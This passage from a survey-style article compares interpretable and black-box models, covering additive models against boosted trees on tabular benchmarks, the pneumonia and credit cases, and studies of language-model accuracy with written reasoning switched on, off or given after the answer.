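| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
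| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The six other models averaged 57.8%. Steerling scored about six percentage points lower, a relative gap of about 10%. It beat two of the six and was nearly 16 points behind the best. The gap was larger after the models were trained to follow instructions. Steerling then scored 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4%.

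These results show that a language model with a concept layer can be useful, but they give little evidence of how much the layer reduces performance. The models also differ in data, training methods and compute, and most of the competitors' scores come from their own developers' reports. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had causes other than the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues found that masking too much text late in pretraining had reduced its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak, and that the training data had contained too little mathematics and code. Further training on a different mixture of data raised its MMLU score from about 30% to 46% and its score on a test of school mathematics from 14% to 44%, with the concept layer still in place.

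## Tabular data: interpretable models against black boxes with added explanations

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes *tabular data* as data in which each row is a single observation and each column a distinct variable. In hospital records and loan applications, the columns already have meanings such as age or income, so a model doesn't have to turn its inputs into named attributes, as a concept bottleneck does with pixels. A model that works directly on these columns can be readable as a whole, which lets a person check how it would treat any applicant instead of reading an explanation of one decision. In benchmarks, readable models are usually less accurate than the best black boxes, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the dataset and the kind of model.

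### Adding up contributions

A *generalized additive model* learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the curve for that feature. For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Suppose a bank uses three features to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. The numbers are invented.

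| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | +0.9 |
| Debt as a share of income | 40% | +0.4 |
| Length of credit history | 12 years | −0.5 |
| Score | | −1.2 |

A score of −1.2 means a 23% risk of default. If a record with no missed payments contributes −0.3 instead of +0.9, the same applicant without the missed payments would score −2.4, an 8% risk. The bank can plot the three curves, which together with the starting value are the entire model. The curves can bend, unlike the straight lines of a linear model, so debt might make no difference up to 30% of income and then matter more and more.

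In a purely additive model, a given feature value contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. If high debt is dangerous only for people with a short credit history and an irregular income, a sum of separate curves cannot express this. Additive models therefore lose performance on data dominated by such high-order interactions. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the additive model in most of the benchmarks below, reduces the problem by adding terms for some pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps.

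Its main black-box competitors are *boosted trees*, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These add up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A single tree can combine several features, so the sum no longer separates into one curve per feature. A post hoc method based on Shapley values can still split one prediction into contributions that look like those in the table above. But two missed payments might count for 0.9 in one application and 0.2 in another, and the list of contributions doesn't show why.

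### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argued that decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice should not rest on black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be equivalent to it, so the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected by the decision may be one of them.

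Rudin also argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. One reason is that, in theory, many different models can be about equally accurate, so one of them may well be simple. Another is that people who can read a model notice faults in their data and fix them. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which later restated this position, points out that most benchmarks use static datasets that nobody cleans or updates after seeing a model's results, so they don't measure this benefit. It adds that interpretable models don't generally lose accuracy even on static data, and extends the claim to computer vision. Its examples include the concept bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues, which lost no accuracy on x-rays but lost some on birds.

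Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, agreed that the trade-off has no rigorous basis but saw much evidence for it in practice. In many domains the best systems are all deep networks. Even heavily compressed networks need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, a large image recognition test. Attempts to replace deep networks with equally accurate simple models typically fail on images and human language. Elton added that people often turn to machine learning because simple models have already failed.

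Elton's examples are mostly images and language, while Rudin's strongest claim is about tabular data, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Benchmarks on such data are therefore the fairest test of Rudin's claim.

### Additive models against boosted trees

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They tried each tunable model with its default settings and with 200 random configurations. The comparison between EBM and boosted trees is nearly controlled, because both learn by boosting trees and had the same tuning budget. A few of EBM's training runs exceeded the one-hour limit, which, if anything, helped it.

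TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 10 datasets out of 11. In 2025 the tuned EBM was rated 1236, compared with 1409 for XGBoost, 1450 for LightGBM and 1475 for CatBoost. These ratings imply that EBM would beat CatBoost on about one dataset in five. Some version of EBM was the best model on two of the 51 datasets.

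The leaderboard had grown to 99 entries by October 2026, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that version. In the table below, the "gap to best" is how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each dataset, averaged over datasets. All the models are tuned except Kumo-Tabular.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Gap to best | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Gap to best |
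|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 949 | 34.6% | 397 | 38.8% |
| EBM | 1220 | 21.2% | 1105 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost | 1336 | 18.1% | 1422 | 11.3% |
| LightGBM | 1368 | 17.7% | 1451 | 11.2% |
| CatBoost | 1389 | 16.9% | 1497 | 10.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 4.4% | 2395 | 0.7% |

Using curves instead of straight lines closes about three-quarters of the gap between a linear model and CatBoost, when each model is scored by how far it falls short of the best method. EBM still loses to CatBoost often, but by a modest margin. The 2025 and 2026 figures imply, very roughly, that EBM's error was 5% to 9% higher than CatBoost's. For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.900, EBM's would be about 0.891 to 0.895. The loss seems to be larger in regression, where the ratings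 imply that CatBoost would win about nine times in ten, but these ratings are uncertain because they are based on only 13 datasets.

Kumo-Tabular is a newer kind of black box called a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained on a large number of synthetic or real tables. It uses a new table's labelled rows as context for its predictions, without any further training. Models of this kind now lead the benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives figures that put one of them, LimiX-2-1016, at a rating of about 2000 in November 2026. By the same rough calculation, EBM's error is about a fifth higher than Kumo-Tabular's, so choosing an additive model now means giving up more accuracy than it did in 2025, even though additive models have not become worse. Elton's point about deep networks now applies to many tables too.

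Other studies are more favourable to additive models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is compatible with TabArena, because a trade-off that isn't strict can still hold on most datasets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review of 143 papers and 430 datasets, found that neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more predictors, but that this advantage had narrowed over time. Additive models remained competitive when data were limited, as the theory of restricted model sets would predict.

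A small gap may also be irrelevant to the decision. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if its gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the rest matters depends on the use. For example, a difference of 0.005 in AUC could be valuable to a large lender but make no practical difference to a clinic with 200 patients.

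### Which readable model

The choice among readable models can matter more than the choice between an additive model and a black box. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, nine on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. They tried at most 50 settings for each model on each dataset. EBM ranked first in regression, although its scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. In classification, EBM had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study can help readers choose among readable models, but it included no boosted trees, so it does not measure how much performance these models lose relative to black boxes.

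Billa and colleagues also compared ordinary decision trees with *optimal sparse trees*. The ordinary method chooses a tree's questions one at a time, such as "more than one missed payment?", while the sparse method searches for the best small tree by considering all the questions together. The sparse trees had far fewer nodes, which made them easier to read, and were only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. The ordinary trees were also limited to six levels of questions to keep them readable.

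A single decision tree can still score far below boosted trees such as XGBoost. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores on seven datasets. Decision trees scored 1.5 to 19 points below XGBoost, and logistic regression, a linear classifier, scored 1.5 to 62 points below. The better of the two was within five points of XGBoost on five datasets but 10 and 19 points behind on the other two, so the average gap would not have predicted the loss on a particular dataset.

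*XNNTab* also introduces an interpretable neural network, which uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal features into ones that people can describe. The network scored between 0.1 points below and 0.8 points above a plain network, so building in explanations essentially did not hurt its performance. But it scored between 6.4 points below and 0.2 points above XGBoost. For tabular data, a plain network may be a fair control but not the best black box available, so someone choosing a model needs both comparisons.

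### A new linear model for every row

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Breaking the Paradox of Explainable Deep Learning*, try to keep both the flexibility of a deep network and the readability of a linear model. Their network $g$ reads a row $x$ and, instead of predicting the answer, generates the weights of a linear classifier for that row alone. The score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = g(x)_c^{\top} x + g(x)_{c,0}$$

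where $g(x)_c$ contains one weight per feature and $g(x)_{c,0}$ is a starting value. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes unimportant ones towards zero. The contribution of feature $m$ is its weight times its value. The design resembles SENN, but uses the table's own columns instead of invented concepts.

Kadra and colleagues tested the explaining network on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows, running each method ten times. Its average rank was almost the same as that of a control network with nearly the same architecture that predicts the class directly, and the difference was not significant. The explaining network was significantly better than decision trees and logistic regression. It ranked below CatBoost and random forests, though not significantly, but every method used default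 settings, so this is weak evidence of how it would compare with tuned boosted trees. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the explaining version of a standard image network scored 87.5% and the plain one 88.8%, a difference within the variation over five runs.

This is good evidence that generating linear weights need not reduce a network's accuracy. But the resulting model is harder to read than an additive model, because its weights change from row to row and come from an opaque network. A reader can see from a weight of 0.8 on debt how the model added up this applicant's score, but not how the score would change if the applicant paid off some of the debt, since the network would then generate new weights. Kadra and colleagues' own tests suggest that this matters. On artificial data with a linear pattern, the explanations scored 0.99 for faithfulness, slightly above the 0.98 of Kernel SHAP,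 a post hoc method explaining a plain network. On data with a non-linear pattern, they scored 0.62, compared with 0.97 for Kernel SHAP.

### Pneumonia and credit

Two well-known cases concern what readable models can do outside benchmarks. Single cases can show that something happens, but not how often.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained additive models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals considered pneumonia patients with asthma high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that relied on such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home. Doctors can see the asthma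 term in an additive model and remove or change it without retraining the rest.

Test accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Test patients from the same hospitals had received the same extra care, so a model that kept the misleading asthma term would score at least as well as one that a doctor had corrected, despite being more dangerous. A post hoc explanation of a black box might also have revealed the pattern, since LIME has exposed misleading features in other models. But a user would have had to examine the right patients and notice that asthma lowered their predicted risk, whereas the additive model lists the term once for everyone.

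The credit case bears more directly on accuracy. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts whether people will repay a home equity credit line, and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead. The model sorted the features into a few groups, such as those about missed payments, calculated a small additive score for each group and combined the scores. The team found that its accuracy was close to that of the black boxes they tried, and FICO gave the entry a special award. Home equity credit data are also among the 51 datasets in TabArena, where additive models usually perform worse than boosted trees, so a competition on this one dataset could not have settled whether interpretable models are generally as accurate as black boxes.

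## Language models with written reasoning switched on and off

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than an additive model and a set of boosted trees, which differ in much more than readability. The same language model can answer the same question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once straight away, so any difference in accuracy must come from the written reasoning or from the instruction that asks for it. Writing the reasoning first greatly improves accuracy in mathematics and logic, makes little difference on most tests of common sense and simple sentiment, and lowers accuracy on some tasks that depend on recognising a pattern.

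Chain of thought is an imperfect test of whether explaining helps, because the model also uses the text to work out its answer. The extra steps could raise accuracy even if a reader learned nothing from them. Written reasoning also uses far more computation than direct answering, and few comparisons control for this difference. Whether the text describes how the model actually reached its answer is a separate question.

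### The 2024 baseline

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, across 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking coin flips, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

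Published experiments may not be typical, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, using one prompt that asked for reasoning and one that asked for an immediate answer. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, "soft reasoning" refers to problems in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries.

| Kind of task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Difference |
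|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

The mathematics average includes GPQA, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions. The models averaged about 24% on GPQA with or without reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not have shown a benefit. The gain on the other mathematics datasets was larger than the average gain in the table, reaching 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

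The small average change on commonsense tests combines gains and losses. On CommonsenseQA, the 14 models averaged 77.9% with reasoning and 79.2% without. With reasoning, they also lost 1.3 points on a test of social situations and gained 2.3 on Winogrande. The most consistent gain was on StrategyQA, where 10 models improved significantly, but its questions deliberately require several steps, such as working out whether Aristotle used a laptop. Reasoning can also help one model and hurt another on the same task. On a puzzle about assigning people to teams, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 17 points and lowered Phi-3 Small's by 14.

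Of the 182 comparisons on knowledge, soft reasoning and common sense, 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of these gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions in both tests by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. The equals sign is a good marker of calculation, but it can't serve as a rule for deciding when to ask for reasoning, because it may not appear until the response.

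A further experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For GSM8K, each model first wrote its plan as a Python program. It then either stated the answer directly from the plan or worked through the plan in writing, and in a third version a Python interpreter ran the program. On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having a plan, and using the interpreter usually worked better than either. A plan is arguably the part that explains the solution, so these results suggest that chain of thought helps mostly by letting the model carry out the steps.

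Sprague and colleagues do not count the 0.7-point difference on other tasks as a success for chain of thought. They say a fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the model's answers to several prompts.

### Switching one model: sentiment and survey answers

Many newer models have a *thinking mode*, a setting that makes them write a reasoning trace in a separate block before answering. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared models with this setting on and off in sentiment analysis. It also compared reasoning models with different models that do not reason, and the two comparisons lead to different conclusions.

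The study's headline loss is 19.9 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, had an F1 score of 97.9, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, scored 78.0. R1 was also trained differently, so written reasoning may not account for the whole gap. When the prompt included examples, both models scored 99.3, so the gap is more likely to come from how R1 handled the instructions than from an inability to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

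Switching one model's thinking mode on and off has a much smaller effect. The table shows the F1 score with thinking minus the score without it for seven models from the Qwen3, Granite and Magistral families. The last column uses whichever number of examples worked best for each mode.

| Task | Range, no examples | Average, no examples | Average, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | −0.9 to +2.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
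| Product reviews, 5 labels | −10.2 to +12.2 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Short comments, 27 emotions | −6.1 to +16.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Written reasoning made almost no difference on film reviews, where the models already scored about 95 or higher. It usually helped when the models classified text into 27 emotions, and Huang and Wang suggest that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing small cues. The largest gain, 16 points, came from the model with the lowest starting score. Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of labels, but the datasets also differ in topic and length, which may also contribute.

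They also describe how thinking can cause errors on an easy review. The model gives too much weight to a minor fault, such as a weak subplot in a film the reviewer loved, and occasionally changes its verdict. This may well happen in individual cases, but in these seven models the resulting errors were rare or balanced by corrections.

In both modes, the prompt asked for a rating and a brief explanation, so the control was not quite direct answering. Asking for an explanation can affect an answer even when the answer comes first.

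The effect of thinking can also depend on how performance is measured. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open models the past survey answers of 500 people in Germany and had them predict those people's answers to 183 other questions. Thinking did not change accuracy, which measured how close each prediction was to the person's real answer. But it improved the rank-order correlation, which measures how well the models predict who will give higher answers than others.

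### Theory of mind and the length of reasoning

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in language models with three benchmarks. HiToM uses stories with nested beliefs, up to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. Two of the models had a thinking mode that could be switched on and off.

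| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM, it hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Reasoning about HiToM's nested beliefs seems to take many dependent steps, so the theory predicts that thinking should help on it. The smaller model's loss therefore needs an explanation.

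Gong and colleagues blame excessive reasoning. When they raised the effort setting of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from lowest to highest, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM also came mostly from its longest responses. However, the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. The limit may have cut off some of those responses before they reached an answer. If it also covered o3's hidden reasoning, raising the effort setting would have made such cutoffs more likely.

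Stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiToM to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking mode on or off. Stopping early would help whether the model was reasoning too much or had too little room to finish. Prompting models to reason step by step with thinking mode off also raised HiToM accuracy, from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Moderate-length reasoning therefore seems to help with nested beliefs. On ToMATO, the best length limit raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score without thinking.

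On the most deeply nested HiToM stories, Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. A system that always picked the right mode would get 146 right, compared with 107 for thinking alone. That is an upper limit, because the system would have to know in advance which mode would succeed.

Other researchers have found that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a result by Wu and colleagues that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. Experiments that control the length are more convincing than a correlation between long reasoning and wrong answers, which may only mean that models write more about hard questions.

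### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where reasoning hurts performance. They gave language models versions of six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate. Reasoning consistently lowered the models' performance on three: learning the hidden rules behind strings of letters from examples, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. People find it hard to put what they know about such patterns into words, and a model that reasons in words may settle on a rule simpler than the real one.

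The largest loss was 36.3 points on the letter strings, but this figure compares o1-preview, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o answering directly. A fairer measure is GPT-4o's loss of about 23 points when it reasoned first. Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Some of these tasks are hard for people because of limits that models do not share, such as a small working memory.

Similar losses appear in practical tasks. In *Don't Overthink Passage Reranking* (2025), Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues trained models to judge a passage's relevance to a search query. Models trained to answer directly generally ranked passages better than models trained to reason first, and switching off the reasoning in the second group improved its rankings. Reasoning pushed the scores towards a firm yes or no, but good ranking also requires identifying partly relevant passages. In *Think or Not Think* (2025),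 Li, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to work with images, with and without written reasoning. On visual perception tasks, including classification, models trained without reasoning did as well or better.

Newer models still show some of these losses. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle individual characters. One task was to decide whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. The results for Qwen3.6-27B cover 800 English and random strings.

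| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The loss with four examples is too large to be chance, and it came from missed palindromes. Thinking lowered the share of palindromes that the model recognised from 91% to 77%, while the model classified almost all non-palindromes correctly in both modes. This is surprising, because written steps should help a model compare letters one pair at a time, and thinking did help when the prompt had no examples. In Gemma4-31B, another recent model, thinking made almost no difference on the four tasks where scores were already near their maximum. Larni and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems.

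*BrainBench*, a test of commonsense puzzles published in March 2026, also found that extended thinking helped on some puzzles and hurt on others. It helped with questions about what a speaker really means, where the model needs to reconsider a wrong literal reading. It hurt on some puzzles about everyday physics and on trick questions about what a phrase refers to, because the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer.

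A model acting as an agent can make the same mistake with its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where an agent with thinking switched on did a calculation without running code and got it wrong, while the same agent with thinking switched off ran code and got it right. In another case, the agent reasoned that a web document was inaccessible and never tried to open it. These are selected examples of failure, so they do not show how often thinking harms agents.

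The evidence on logic puzzles and images comes from models that their developers trained separately. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with "instruct" models from the same families on six benchmarks. The thinking models were more accurate on four. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the thinking models scored 54.1% and the instruct models 58.4%. The instruct models took more shortcuts there, and these often led to correct answers. Some prompts also asked the instruct models to reason step by step, so the comparison is partly between long and short reasoning.

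On visual puzzles, thinking seems to help models by letting them recover from mistakes. When a judge model found at least one fault in the reasoning, thinking models still reached the right answer 23.0% of the time, compared with 8.4% for instruct models. Across the three image benchmarks, thinking models were less likely to ignore the image (36.0% of responses versus 47.4%) but more likely to describe something that was not in it (24.7% versus 18.0%). A longer description gives a model more chances to state something false, much as longer explanations led to more misreadings in Shi and colleagues' text experiments.

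What a model writes in its reasoning also affects its accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Telling it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning and to identify the relevant area of knowledge raised accuracy to 90.6%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

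### Justifying the answer afterwards

Most explanations people want from a model can come after the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) tested whether just asking for one improves the answer. The control prompt ended with "State the final answer immediately." The other prompt added "and justify your answer." Across 13 models and 9 benchmarks, accuracy was higher with the second prompt in 99 of the 117 combinations (84.62%).

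As in a joint model that answers first, the text of the justification cannot influence the answer. The request for it can, because it is part of the prompt. If $x$ is the question and $\delta_{\text{justify}}$ is the instruction, the model first draws the answer $y$ and then the justification $c$:

$$y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \delta_{\text{justify}}), \qquad c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \delta_{\text{justify}}, y)$$

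The model could even stop after the answer without changing it.

Sin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to justify its answer prepares for the justification while computing the answer. They cite evidence from Wu, Morris and Levine that language models compute information for later tokens in advance. Alternatively, the word "justify" may make the model continue in the style of careful texts, which are more often correct.

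The researchers tested whether the justification itself matters by asking three models to write other kinds of text after the answer. The direct scores below are these models' averages.

| Requested after the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7% | 41.6% | 20.8% |
| A summary | 32.6% | 43.5% | 20.2% |
| A statement of confidence | 34.5% | 44.4% | 21.1% |
| A justification | 35.9% | 45.3% | 21.8% |

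Asking for a justification worked best on all three, so the gain does not come only from being asked to write more. But its lead over asking for a statement of confidence was only about a point, and the confidence prompt also asked for a brief explanation. Much of the gain on MMLU-Pro came from one model, Llama-3.1 8B.

Sin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15.57%, but the average gain over all 117 combinations was only about 2.1 percentage points. Low starting scores exaggerate relative gains, most of all on competition mathematics. On one set of olympiad problems, Llama-3.1 8B improved from 1.44% to 2.88%, a relative gain of 100%, but the percentages imply only six more correct answers out of 416.

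| Benchmark | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (school competitions) | 25.0% | 3.0 |
| HMMT (olympiad-style problems) | 23.1% | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 10.1% | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 3.2% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.1% | 0.2 |

The method's relative gain was twice as large on HMMT as on GPQA, but GPQA gained four times as many points. The 84.62% figure counts every improvement, including many of less than a point that could be due to chance. Still, such a large number of small gains in the same direction is good evidence of a real average effect.

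Training can strengthen the effect. Sin and colleagues trained ten open models to write justifications for given answers, leaving the answers out of the loss. The trained models beat the prompt in 73% of settings. In all nine settings of a smaller test with three seeds, leaving the answers out of the loss gave better results than including them, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The method resembles the answer-first distillation of Wadhwa and colleagues, except that each model learned from its own text.

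Writing the reasoning first is still much more effective on problems that need working out. The last two columns below show two recent commercial models with thinking set to low.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, direct | GPT-5.4-Mini, direct | Haiku 4.5, justified after | GPT-5.4-Mini, justified after | Haiku 4.5, thinking first | GPT-5.4-Mini, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 35.1% | 31.7% | 37.3% | 32.8% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
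| GSM8K | 48.9% | 52.6% | 49.9% | 53.0% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 44.7% | 57.5% | 65.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.7% | 54.5% | 59.9% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60.9% | 60.6% | 70.6% | 62.9% | 85.4% | 87.7% |

Thinking raised GPQA scores by about 20 points, so the 2024 finding of no gain on that test no longer holds. None of these benchmarks resembles the tasks where reasoning hurts performance, so the table does not show that newer models have overcome this problem.

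The wording of the control can also accidentally create a large difference. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 23.5% on AMC 8 when told to answer immediately, and 91.8% when the prompt also asked for a justification. With the shorter instruction, the model left its thinking block empty on 78% of the problems. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes, where thinking lowered accuracy only when the prompt contained examples. If those examples showed only answers, the model may have copied them and cut its reasoning short.

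### Post hoc explanations as prompts

A post hoc explanation cannot change the accuracy of the model it explains, but it can change the accuracy of another model that is given the explanation as input. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a method called AMPLIFY. The method starts with a small language model, such as GPT-2 or BERT, and finds examples that this model confidently gets wrong. A post hoc method, such as a gradient-based one, then scores how much each word in an example contributes to the correct label. The highest-scoring words go into a template that presents them as important clues to the right answer. A large model is given several such examples before it answers a new question.

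Krishna and colleagues reported accuracy improvements of about 10% to 25% on a range of tasks, including some where chain of thought with human-written examples had done poorly. For the hamburger question, an example produced by their method might list "hamburger" and "friends" as clues for "have fun". The method needs no human-written explanations, and the small model takes little compute to run.

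The explanations describe the small model, so a user cannot learn from them why the large model gave its answer. They serve as hints about which words matter, much like the highlighted words that raised BERT's accuracy in Rajani and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gain may also come from choosing difficult examples, which would be useful in a prompt even without explanations.

### Tokens and delay

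In tests by Sin and colleagues, models that answered directly reached the answer after a median of 10.5 tokens. When the prompt also requested a justification, the median was 10.9 tokens, and the answer took at most 0.07 seconds longer. The justification itself takes more tokens, but the user can see the answer first.

Reasoning before answering delays the answer. Sin and colleagues estimate that it usually takes around ten times as many tokens. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for a marginal gain, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

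Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the task. In Huang and Wang's experiments without examples in the prompt, thinking made Qwen3-32B take 3.9 times as long to classify a film review and raised its score by half a point. It made Qwen3-14B take 8 times as long to identify an emotion and raised its score by 6.5 points. The most extreme case was Magistral, which took 54 times as long to identify emotions and gained 8.8 points when the prompt included examples.

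Adding examples to the prompt can improve accuracy while adding less time than thinking does. On product reviews, Magistral scored 66.1 without thinking or examples. Thinking raised this to 78.3 and took 20 times as long, while examples alone raised it to 81.6. Examples make the prompt longer, but a model can process a prompt in parallel, while it has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

An operator can also use a *router*, a small model that predicts whether a question will benefit from reasoning and switches thinking on only if the expected gain justifies the extra computation. Sin and colleagues recommend this approach, with thinking for algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games, and direct answers for simple facts and general knowledge. The router's mistakes add to the system's error. Answering a multi-step problem directly can reduce performance by tens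 of points, while needless thinking about a film review mostly wastes time. When the router's prediction is uncertain, switching thinking on is therefore safer, unless reasoning is known to hurt performance on that task.

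## Which explanations describe the model more accurately

Written reasoning can raise a model's accuracy and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In direct tests, post hoc methods have been more reliable than language models' own explanations at identifying which parts of the input affect a prediction. Reasoning written before the answer has been more useful for predicting what a model will do next, and explanations made of steps that a program executed have been more useful than ones written afterwards.

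### How to test an explanation

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that nobody has a correct explanation of a large language model to compare other explanations with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, mostly in three ways.

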